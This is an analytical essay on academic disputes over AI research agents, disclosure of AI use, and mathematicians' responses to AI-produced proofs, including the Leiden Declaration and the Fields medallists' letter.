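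Messing and Tucker are most concerned about the institutions around research. Agents can do much of what students do as research assistants, such as searching the literature and labelling data, at lower cost. Scholars at poor universities would gain help they could not otherwise afford, but students would lose the jobs in which they learn to do research. Messing and Tucker do not claim to know which effect will be larger. Unlike Kustov, they do not say that academics have a duty to use the tools.

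### A double standard?

Kustov argues that critics hold AI to a standard that human research has never met. He calls much of the academic literature human "slop". Many published findings fail when others repeat the study, researchers adjust analyses until a result looks significant, and senior professors put their names on papers that others wrote. In a sympathetic post, *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI*, Miller (2026) quotes his remark that academics routinely cite papers after reading only the abstract. "Human hallucination rates in academia are not tracked at all," Kustov adds, whereas companies measure their models' hallucination rates.

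This is a fair reply to critics who compare AI's worst output with the best human scholarship. The useful comparison is with what researchers would have produced without the tool. But the faults of human research do not excuse adding more faulty work, and agents produce papers much faster than people do. Pepinsky can get a draft article from a data set and its codebook in ten minutes, probably with correct statistics and a wrong interpretation. By January he had seen at least half a dozen AI-written submissions at the *Journal of East Asian Studies*, which he works for. Karpf thinks that peer review, already close to breaking, will not survive this.

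Speed also makes an old statistical problem worse. Researchers usually call a result significant if it would occur by chance no more than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. If twenty people run independent tests for effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With a hundred tests it is over 99 per cent. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the figures would differ, but the risk still grows with the number of tests. Messing and Tucker call this "collective p-hacking" and imagine hundreds of researchers with agents working on one data set. It can happen without anyone cheating if journals publish the significant results and not the others.

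Agents could also reduce the problem. Kustov wants journals to check automatically, at submission, that a paper's data and code reproduce its results. Messing and Tucker expect researchers to repeat one another's analyses more often. Andy Hall of Stanford University has tried something similar on his own work. In *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, Grossmann interviews him about an agent that extended one of his published papers in an hour. Hall has since compared the result with an extension done by hand. However, journals have had easy ways to demand code for years, and many have not used them.

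In the other version of his argument, Kustov says that critics apply a "one-drop rule" by treating any trace of AI as contaminating a paper. The term comes from the American doctrine that a single Black ancestor made a person Black. By that logic, he says, critics would also have to condemn spell-checkers, Google searches and research assistants. The comparison with spell-checkers is weak because they do not supply claims. Research assistants are a closer comparison, but papers normally thank them by name, which is an argument for disclosing AI use.

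Kustov makes the same sort of comparison about originality. Critics say that LLMs only recombine what they have read, and he answers that most social theory recombines ideas too. His example of new knowledge is the thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found, one of them 27 years old. That disproves the claim that LLMs can find nothing new. It is weaker evidence that they can produce new theories of voting or migration, because a programmer can confirm a vulnerability by exploiting it and nobody can test a theory so directly.

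### Status and who benefits

Some adopters think that opposition to AI protects established academics. Kevin Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, fears that professors who ban AI will become a "dockworkers union of knowledge", blocking a better technology to preserve their way of life. Kustov adds that AI agents let junior scholars attempt projects that previously needed a large team like the economist Raj Chetty's.

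Anthropic's survey fits this argument in one respect. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used coding agents every week, compared with less than half that share of tenured professors. But the company offers a simpler explanation, that junior researchers work directly with code and face more pressure to publish. Other results point the opposite way. Respondents at leading universities were 40 per cent more likely than others to use agents, and those with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, even within the same disciplines and career stages. If agents bring an advantage, in early 2026 it was going largely to people who already had other advantages. Messing and Tucker think the gap could widen, because investors are subsidising subscriptions and prices may rise.

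The professors could be right even if their motives were selfish, and the same is true of the qualitative researchers Goh accused. Munger's position is more careful than his comparison with dockworkers suggests. He does not want academics to produce a hundred times as many papers, and he points out that they hardly read the existing ones. Reading does not count towards promotion, and several academics have told him privately that they have no time for it. He wants them to spend the time that AI saves on reading and on helping amateurs avoid basic mistakes in the surveys they now run themselves.

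### The journal article as a score

Karpf's reply is sarcastic, but he agrees that the journal article is probably dead as the main unit of academic production and that this is a massive change. Universities hire and promote largely by counting articles and ranking the journals, because no committee can read everything in every field. He says that if an agent can assemble a literature review, data, a regression and a passable discussion, hiring committees are "measuring the wrong thing".

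His answer is "good riddance". He thinks journal articles are how academics keep score, while the purpose of social science is to learn about people, power and society. The pressure to publish had already taught young researchers to write barely acceptable papers and submit them to one journal after another until three reviewers let one through. He says that people who think Claude Code is a better social scientist than they are are probably right, but only because at some point they gave up interesting questions for the race to publish.

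Karpf does not want a ban. In 2007 he built an index of American political blogs, first counting by hand and then with a program that his father wrote. They stopped in 2010 because the work had become too much trouble. Today he would have an agent write the program, while staying close enough to the data to notice strange errors. He also thinks agents could be useful for maintaining data sets that would otherwise be neglected.

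He considers AI a much smaller crisis than the decades of cuts to universities and, more recently, the political attacks on them in the United States, including years of harassment of people who study misinformation. He thinks that with more jobs and money, academics could have enjoyed testing the new tools together and comparing notes at conferences. This explains well why the argument became so bitter, but it does not help a department choose between two candidates this year. His advice to stop chasing publications is also hard for junior scholars to follow because, as he says himself, they have six years to publish enough for tenure.

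Messing and Tucker report a suggestion that committees give more weight to talks, in which candidates have to show a deep understanding of the work. This would give committees some of the information they used to get from a list of articles, but would also favour confident speakers.

Miranda Yaver, another political scientist, answered Kustov with an essay called "In Defense of Good Writing", which Karpf recommends. The defence of writing has wide support even among people who use agents. Turgut Keskinturk describes a debate in his department in March 2026 in *The Anxiety of Influence in Scholarly Writing* (2026). Nearly everyone agreed that AI was enormously helpful for programming and data analysis, but several colleagues said they had never used it for scholarly writing and never would, because they thought it profoundly harmful to scholarship. The pattern was similar in Anthropic's survey.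 Only a third of respondents who used AI had ever had it draft prose, while 97 per cent of agent users and 77 per cent of the rest had used it to write code. Kustov argues that the rigour of research lies in thinking and checking, regardless of who writes the text. That holds for a paragraph that reports a result, but many scholars work out what they think by writing.

By August 2026, some fields were seeing the surge in submissions that both sides had predicted. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that journal editors at conferences in applied linguistics and writing studies described submissions doubling or tripling within a year. Munger had predicted a rise of 50 per cent at leading political science journals. The editors' estimates are informal, but they suggest that Anthropic found no extra journal submissions in March because people had only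 recently begun to use agents.

### Criticism of last year's models

Adopters also complain that published criticism describes models that companies have since replaced. In *AI as Normal Science*, Munger looks back over nearly three years of studies showing that ChatGPT could or could not do something, and judges that "very little of this research is relevant today". Bowman raises the same objection, but in his examples the researchers could have tested a newer model. Now even a careful researcher may find that the model is gone by the time a journal accepts the paper.

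Findings about AI can quickly become outdated. METR first found that AI slowed down professional programmers fixing small bugs in code they knew well, and sceptics had good reason to quote this result. Messing and Tucker report that in METR's update, with better models and agents, AI made programmers faster. METR also had trouble finding people willing to do the comparison tasks without AI. One of Pepinsky's claims may be outdated too. In January he gave drawing maps as an example of something AI could not do, but the list of posts beside Pepinsky (2026), *Academic Writing and AI*, includes one from June called "AI Generated Maps of Southeast Asia Are Here".

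The complaint that studies test outdated models answers only objections about capability, and it applies equally to favourable studies. For example, Messing and Tucker quote an estimate, from data that end in July 2024, that researchers who wrote with LLMs became 36 per cent more productive. If adopters may answer every failure by pointing to the next model, no test can count against them. The quick alternative to journals is mostly blog posts about personal experience, which are current but have no control group.

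Researchers can sometimes be both quick and careful. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, ran 23,652 AI reviews of conference papers between 23 October and 5 November 2026, for about 1,380 dollars, and reported the results that month. Their method works for questions that a program can answer in bulk, but finding out whether students lose a skill over a degree will still take years.

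### What Kustov conceded

In his second post Kustov conceded points about fieldwork, the loss of skill and his own tone. He expects research that involves going somewhere and talking to people to become more valuable, because an AI agent cannot do it. Dan Cohen, a historian at Northeastern University, worries that the opposite will happen. He compares papers written with AI to the work of nineteenth-century scholars who wrote from their home libraries, and says that this time "the armchair has a jet engine on the back". Both could be right, since fieldwork may become more valuable to knowledge while the people who do it lose jobs to colleagues with longer publication lists, unless committees change what they count. *Is AI taking over social science research?* (2026), a comment by a qualitative researcher, notes that quantitative researchers dominate this debate, which may be why fieldwork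 came up as a concession rather than a starting point.

Because of his concession about skill, Kustov plans to ban devices from his substantive classes so that students learn the foundations, though he uses AI extensively in his own research. The ban resembles Coles's supervised examinations, and with it Kustov in effect accepts much of the Dutch letter's argument about the purpose of a degree. His division between teaching and research leaves open how doctoral students should work, since they are learning to do research while producing it. Anthropic's survey found them among the heaviest users of agents.

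### Does disclosing AI use cost authors?

Messing and Tucker expect declarations of AI use to become as common as declarations of conflicts of interest. Kustov thinks a universal disclosure rule cannot last, because it puts honest authors at a disadvantage to those who use AI secretly. He would require disclosure only where silence misleads people about what they are paying for, as at a live concert or in a personal memoir. "Is AI taking over social science research?" agrees that disclosure is not viable while the debate is so toxic.

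Suppose that disclosing AI use reduces an author's reputation by c, and that an author who hides it loses L if anyone finds out, which happens with probability q. A selfish author will hide AI use whenever qL is less than c. Kustov's argument assumes that c is substantial and q is small, and researchers have some evidence on both.

There is good evidence that disclosing AI use can reduce trust outside science. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, in which more than 5,000 participants consistently trusted people less when those people admitted using AI. The figure academics quote about papers is less reliable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that disclosure lowers the perceived quality of manuscripts by 0.32 points, but that number comes from an experiment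 in which people rated argumentative essays on a five-point scale. The experiment involved no journals or peer reviewers.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) found no such penalty among machine-learning experts, who compared three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one generated by an LLM and one edited by an LLM. Fifty-five per cent of those who knew which was which preferred the edited version. These readers work on AI, and an abstract is a small part of a paper, so the result may not apply to a historian reviewing an article.

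Leysen and colleagues came closest to the real situation, though their reviewers were AI models. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a leading machine-learning conference that requires a statement of AI use, and changed only the statement. Six models then reviewed each paper with several versions of it. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference, with every average rating within 0.13 points of the "no AI" rating on a ten-point scale. With a statement that an agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review, three of the six models rated the papers significantly lower, the harshest by about half a point. All six penalised papers whose statement attributed them entirely to AI.

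Half a point can matter for a paper near the line between acceptance and rejection. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27 per cent of papers, three AI reviewers penalised the use of agents. When accepted papers disclosed an agent, any one of these reviewers, working alone, rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of them than it did on a second reading without the disclosure. Leysen and colleagues used one wording for each level of AI use, and their statement about agents was blunter than most real ones. They know of no study that has tested whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, though it would be surprising if no reviewers marked papers down for it, given how some linguists and qualitative researchers feel about generated text.

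Few journal articles disclose AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University, who found that 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 declared the use of AI writing tools, about one for every 40 that showed statistical signs of AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors fear suspicion, but they did not test this, and authors may not think that polishing their English needs a declaration. Disclosure is much more common when a venue asks directly. Leysen and colleagues cite a finding that 64 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026 carried a statement on AI use, nearly all of them mentioning editing or polishing.

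Economists' working papers give some further evidence that fear is not the whole explanation. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that 1,167 of 16,300 papers written after 2022, about 7 per cent, disclosed AI use. If reputation were the main worry, solo authors should be the most reluctant to disclose, because readers would know who used the tool. In the raw data, they disclosed more often than teams of any size, though they may also have used AI more.

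For prose, the chance of discovery, q, is also higher than Kustov allows. He has said that AI detectors do not work, but *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, reviews tests of one of them, Pangram. The largest test found that it wrongly flagged human writing about once in 10,000 texts. That rate does not show how much AI text Pangram misses, and no detector of prose can tell whether an agent ran the regression. Authors who write the article themselves but let agents do the analysis therefore have the least to fear from not disclosing it, although the analysis may matter more to readers.

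Journals could lower c instead of giving up on disclosure. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* finds that publishers' policies tell authors to declare their use of AI but give reviewers almost no guidance on how to treat the declaration. Only Wiley states that disclosed use is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect the statement but hide it from AI reviewers, much as they hide authors' names. Their own paper declares that Claude helped to design the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text. Hiding such a statement until after the decision would protect authors during review, and readers could still see it on publication. But reviewers would not know when to check an agent's analysis with particular care, unless the journal checked the code and data of every paper.

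## The Leiden Declaration: mathematicians on AI companies' claims

In June 2026 mathematicians issued a declaration to their whole profession that made disclosing AI use one of its first rules. The Leiden Declaration (2026) also advised governments not to "believe the hype". Several newspapers took this to mean that AI could not really do mathematics, but the advice concerned why and how companies announce mathematical results. The distinction matters because over the next six months AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had wanted for decades.

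### Sixteen authors

In *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, the Eindhoven mathematician Jim Portegies traces the idea for the declaration to a pub in Cambridge. It took shape in September 2025, when about sixty people from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden for a week on the mechanisation of mathematical research. They included philosophers, historians and social scientists as well as mathematicians. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months drafting the text, with Portegies as convenor, and asked other mathematicians for comments. One of the sixteen, Michael Harris of Columbia University, describes the drafters' relations to AI as "extremely varied" in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner (2026).

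The Leiden Declaration appeared on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide federation of national mathematical bodies. Gizmodo counted more than 130 signatories that day and quoted the IMU's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, as saying he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The Declaration's website later listed 2,616 names, and the number had passed 3,000 by late July. *Nature* backed the Declaration in an editorial, according to Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026). The signatures show broad support, but nobody counted the mathematicians who read the text and decided not to sign.

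### Values and threats

The authors name five values of mathematical research and a threat to go with each, though the third pair fits loosely.

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proof gives certainty, and understanding of why a result is true | Models produce plausible arguments with errors that reviewers struggle to find |
| Named authors take the credit and the responsibility | Models restate published work without citing it, and companies train on it without permission |
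| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Careers come to depend on AI, which puts people who lack it or refuse it at a disadvantage |
| Mathematicians judge work by its depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases, before other mathematicians can examine them |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and understand the answers | Companies favour questions that suit their systems, and understanding disappears |

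The Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, to remain responsible for every proof they publish, and to consider whether a smaller or non-commercial system would do. It asks mathematical societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to support public laboratories independent of industry. It also suggests that preserving the discipline's values may be worth a delay in getting results. Unlike the Dutch universities' letter, it does not call for a ban.

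Several of these worries, such as companies steering research towards problems that suit their systems, make sense only if AI can do a good deal of mathematics. The authors also explain why the industry is interested in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A company can therefore generate endless problems, let a model attempt them and reward the attempts that pass, without paying anyone to mark them. The authors call it an "assumption" that skill gained this way carries over to reasoning in general. Portegies seems less doubtful. He told the Dutch newspaper NRC, in Harris's rough translation, that as AI improves in mathematics its general reasoning improves too.

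### "Don't believe the hype"

The two-sentence passage that made the news is one of four recommendations to policymakers. The authors write that the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do, and they ask policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reports of mathematical results. They plainly suspect exaggeration, but they do not deny that the systems prove theorems.

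The declaration's fourth threat expands on this complaint. When a company publishes a result in a blog post "on market timelines", often without a paper, it tends to play down the earlier human work that made the result possible. It also encourages the public to judge a commercial product's general reasoning by its success on one mathematical task. This second objection applies even when the result is correct.

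Journalists often departed from the declaration's text. An AFP story, published by The Star as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, said the signatories had warned governments about "systems' maths abilities", a phrase the declaration does not contain. Tangermann's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI*, for the technology site Futurism, said they were "throwing cold water on claims of a revolution in the field". The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* was closer to the text, explaining that the authors do not oppose AI in mathematics but object to how companies treat mathematical work. However, it miscounted the authors and credited them with a passage on a Google system that they never mention.

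The journalists had some excuse, because the declaration's own press release lists "overhyping of results" among the threats and says it leads to "overestimation of AI capabilities". The University of Oxford (2026) repeated the phrase in its summary. Someone who read only these would reasonably conclude that the mathematicians thought AI was worse at mathematics than the companies claimed.

In Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, Harris complained about the coverage of the Declaration. Many reports presented it as a reply to an announcement that OpenAI had made two weeks earlier, but the authors had been discussing the date for more than a month and did not know the announcement was coming. He also resented the suggestion that they were afraid, as when *Science* called the text a "public cry for help", and wrote that outrage was a more accurate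 description. He did not object to reports that read the line about hype as a warning that the models are unreliable. If companies have been using mathematicians' praise to reassure investors, he suggested, the Declaration's greatest effect might be to make those investors nervous.

### Scholze and Tao

The Declaration's endorsers include two winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Peter Scholze, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, avoids AI, while Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, has for years been the best-known advocate of using it in mathematics.

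Scholze, endorsing the declaration in the press release, compares mathematical ideas to children, who need years of care. He would not have his children educated by AI, and says, "I am pondering my mathematical ideas without use of AI". He also tries not to read AI-generated text. Since he believes the goal of research is human understanding, a stronger model would give him no reason to change these habits.

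Tao commented on an early draft, and a Hacker News discussion, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, quotes him as endorsing the text "wholeheartedly". Tao (2026) gave his reason in a social media post on the day of publication. He argued that mathematicians used to pass on most of what they valued informally, from supervisor to student, and told the public about only a few aims, such as solving open problems. This worked while the discipline mostly ran itself, but companies can now set powerful AI to pursue the aims the public has heard of and neglect the unstated ones. Karpf's complaint about using journal articles to keep score is similar.

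The week before the Declaration appeared, OpenAI released a video in which Tao praised what its products could do for research. Harris told AFP that Tao was very generous, but that it was unhealthy to keep treating one person as the voice of mathematics.

Scholze and Tao could both sign the declaration because it leaves each mathematician to decide which tools to use, "or whether to use them at all". They agree on disclosure, credit and the conduct of companies.

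### Two claims about Erdős problems

Two OpenAI announcements, seven months apart, show why the Leiden Declaration distrusted this kind of publicity and also why distrust is not enough. Both concerned problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues these problems on a website, which lists 1,217 of them, 652 unsolved, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's abilities.

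In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation". A problem listed as "open" on his site was only one he did not know a solution to, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts. Yann LeCun, who had defended Galactica in 2022, was among those who mocked the claim.

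This was hype on any of the usual definitions, because a look at the papers GPT-5 had found would have shown that the problems were already solved. But Olson (2025), in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, concluded too much from it when she wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". A program that can find forgotten solutions is useful, and it was OpenAI's staff who mistook them for new ones.

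In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. The problem is to place *n* points on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid whose neighbouring points are one unit apart, each inner point is one unit from four others, which gives nearly 2*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid so that a unit is five steps long puts each inner point one unit from twelve others, which gives nearly 6*n* pairs. Four of the twelve lie five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight lie three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Other spacings give still more pairs, but the number grows only slightly faster than *n*.

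Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement", meaning the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n* raised to some fixed power greater than 1.

This claim held up. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof and wrote a companion paper, which OpenAI released with its announcement. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes one of them, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, calling the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result by an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself.

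Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, who co-wrote the Declaration, also accepted the disproof. In the press release he objected instead that academics could not use the model, that OpenAI had not properly credited related ideas, and that it had disclosed too little about its methods and the resources it used.

OpenAI publicised both claims itself, so how they were announced was a poor guide to whether they were true. But in May it had independent experts check the work first, which is close to what the Declaration asks governments to do.

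### Mathematicians who did not sign

Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the Declaration. In a July blog post, *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he said he was glad it existed but thought some of its assertions were too confident. The post goes through the threats one by one. He thought unreliable proofs were less of a problem than a year earlier, because the best models made far fewer mistakes and other programs could now translate a proof into Lean. He had just had a complicated paper translated without knowing any Lean. He also did not worry much about exaggerated results, since plenty of people point them out in public. Bloom's correction in 2025 is a good example, though a politician who saw the first post might never have seen the reply.

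Gowers has deeper doubts about the Leiden Declaration's statement that credit and responsibility belong to humans. He asks what this means for the unit distance problem, whose solution nobody has credited to a human. He imagines that one person gets a model to solve an important problem in a single attempt, and another makes sense of the solution and explains it so that colleagues can learn from it. He would give most of the credit to the second person. This would be a large change for a profession that awards its prizes to whoever proves a theorem first.

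He most fears the loss of mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed every mathematician, the literature would survive, but it would take decades for anyone to make sense of it. AI could have a similar effect more gently if nobody saw a reason to spend years becoming an expert. He suggests that mathematicians could select the best of what AI produces and write good books about it, but wonders why AI would not soon write better ones.

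David Bachman, a mathematician who writes about AI, is more critical in his reply, *The Leiden Declaration*. He says that the declaration itself states the values of mathematics well, but that its recommendations protect the customs of mathematics instead. By custom, a paper cites only the results it uses directly, not the results behind those. As AI proofs build on one another, the human work will sink further down the chain, even if companies cite perfectly. He also asks what mathematicians should do with a proof that nobody can read. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might be true and have no proof shorter than ten billion lines.

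Bachman says the authors are largely silent on this, which is slightly unfair, because they suggest that societies might require a human description of the central arguments in any machine-generated proof. But they do not say what should happen to a correct proof that nobody manages to describe.

### Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

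A dispute over credit began at once. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working together on closely related problems and had announced results about twelve hours earlier. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Live Science reported that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Both teams built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

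Three days later 25 Fields medallists, including Scholze and Tao, published a second declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It is much shorter than the Leiden text. The medallists concede in the first sentence that LLMs "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object to companies using such problems as benchmarks. They argue that a famous problem is valuable because the people who solve it usually have to invent new ideas, which others then spend years simplifying until students can learn them, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers skips those years of work. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

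Tao's opinion of the industry had changed since the spring. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now called the OpenAI video "that infamous advertisement" and said companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI regardless of its value to society.

Gowers did not sign this declaration either. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disputes the statement that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems, and he does not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

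Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the competing companies, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not digested, and compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took exceptional skill and now takes a cheap receiver. The comparison works for people who need a theorem to build something. It fits the medallists less well, because sailors wanted to know their position, whereas the medallists say they want to understand the mathematics.

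The other reply is by Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agrees that understanding is the point but thinks the medallists wasted a chance. He says companies were always going to have different goals, and that it is strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing publications when universities have judged mathematicians by their publication lists for decades. He would have liked 25 of the most influential people in the field to demand a different system of rewards.

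Mathematicians also began to argue that talk of AI's progress was not hype. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president about the possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Green (2026) says people often ask whether such warnings are only company hype. He answers that he and his colleagues can see for themselves that "we should be very worried about the speed of development". Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he has worked with the AI industry.

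This is consistent with the Leiden Declaration's advice that policymakers get their information from independent mathematicians. Three months later, independent mathematicians told policymakers that the abilities were real. Speed in mathematics is still only indirect evidence of danger elsewhere.

### The proofs of November

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, produced with extensive help from AI, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI also appeared that month, so the conjecture is no longer an example of an open problem.

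Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The statement concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables both are sums of products, one for every way of picking one number from each row and column, and they differ only in the signs. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 quintillion such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent over ordinary numbers grows faster than any fixed power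 of the table's size, so it has no comparable shortcut. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean.

The same day, three academics, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted an algorithm of the fastest possible kind for connecting the points of a network at the lowest total cost, solving another problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using a model from OpenAI. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

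### What happened to the five concerns

These results largely resolve the worry about unreliable proofs, at least for the famous problems. If Lean accepts a proof, people need only confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had written a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The proof ran to about 13 million lines, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project with the same aim, verified it independently. The worry remains for the thousands of ordinary papers with no formal version. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who heads computer science at Oxford, said when the Declaration appeared that wrong AI-written drafts are easy to produce and that later work would build on them.

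The Navier–Stokes dispute made the concern about credit more pressing. A proof checker cannot show where an idea came from, and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's model or its records. One of the two people who may have lost priority works for a rival company, so the dispute was not simply between a company and academics.

The evidence on access is mixed. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do about a century of work for one agent, which few mathematics departments could afford. But three academics produced the network algorithm with a commercially available model. That is encouraging for researchers who can pay for such models and want to use them, though it does not help those who, like Scholze, do not want to use them.

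Companies still announce results on their own timetable, and two of them releasing proofs of the same theorem on the same day looks like a race. They do now attach proofs that others can check, which they did not always do. In September mathematicians also formed a group, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise AI companies on their dealings with the discipline, and OpenAI has consulted it on how to release results. Its members include Gowers, who signed neither declaration, the medallist Martin Hairer, who signed the second, and Ulrike Tillmann, the IMU vice-president who endorsed the first. The group has no power to delay an announcement. These changes do not address the Declaration's other complaint about publicity, that people take mathematical success as proof of general reasoning, since most work is harder to check than a theorem.

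Concern about understanding has become much stronger. Aaronson wrote in late November that an AI-assisted paper settling a question about quantum proofs would have been among the best results of 2025, and that he had almost forgotten it within days. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and by November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

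The committee is testing what the Leiden authors and the medallists say they value, without forbidding any tool. A video is an imperfect test, since an author can rehearse an explanation that a chatbot wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with questions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory professors has proposed a stricter approach for hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and would examine how well the candidate understands them. This is close to the change in rewards that Doğan wanted from the medallists. It would also reduce the advantage of researchers who can afford the most agents, because a long list of theorems would no longer count for much.

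## What researchers in general say and do: the Nature and Wiley surveys

In June 2026, the month of the Leiden Declaration, *Nature* published a poll of scientists with seemingly contradictory results. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*, 63 per cent of the 1,907 respondents thought that the risks of using tools such as LLMs to help analyse data and literature outweigh the benefits. Yet two thirds used AI in their research at least once a month, and nearly 60 per cent believed they would fall behind if they did not use it. Earlier surveys by the publisher Wiley had found that both the use of AI and worry about it were rising.

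### Nature's polls

Forty-eight per cent of the respondents in 2026 felt negative about AI, 30 per cent positive and 22 per cent neutral. Thirty-one per cent thought it was currently harming science, and 23 per cent thought it was helping. A quarter used AI models for research every day, about as many every week and 15 per cent every month, while 34 per cent never did.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 29 per cent of respondents used AI and also thought the risks of LLMs were greater than the benefits. The real overlap was probably larger, because it would be as low as 29 per cent only if every non-user thought the same about the risks.

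As in the AAAI survey, people chose whether to take part. If those who thought the risks greater were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only about 46 per cent of scientists would hold that opinion, not a majority. Nobody knows how strong this effect was, or even its direction, since AI enthusiasts may also have been more likely to reply. More replies would not have helped unless they came from a different mix of people.

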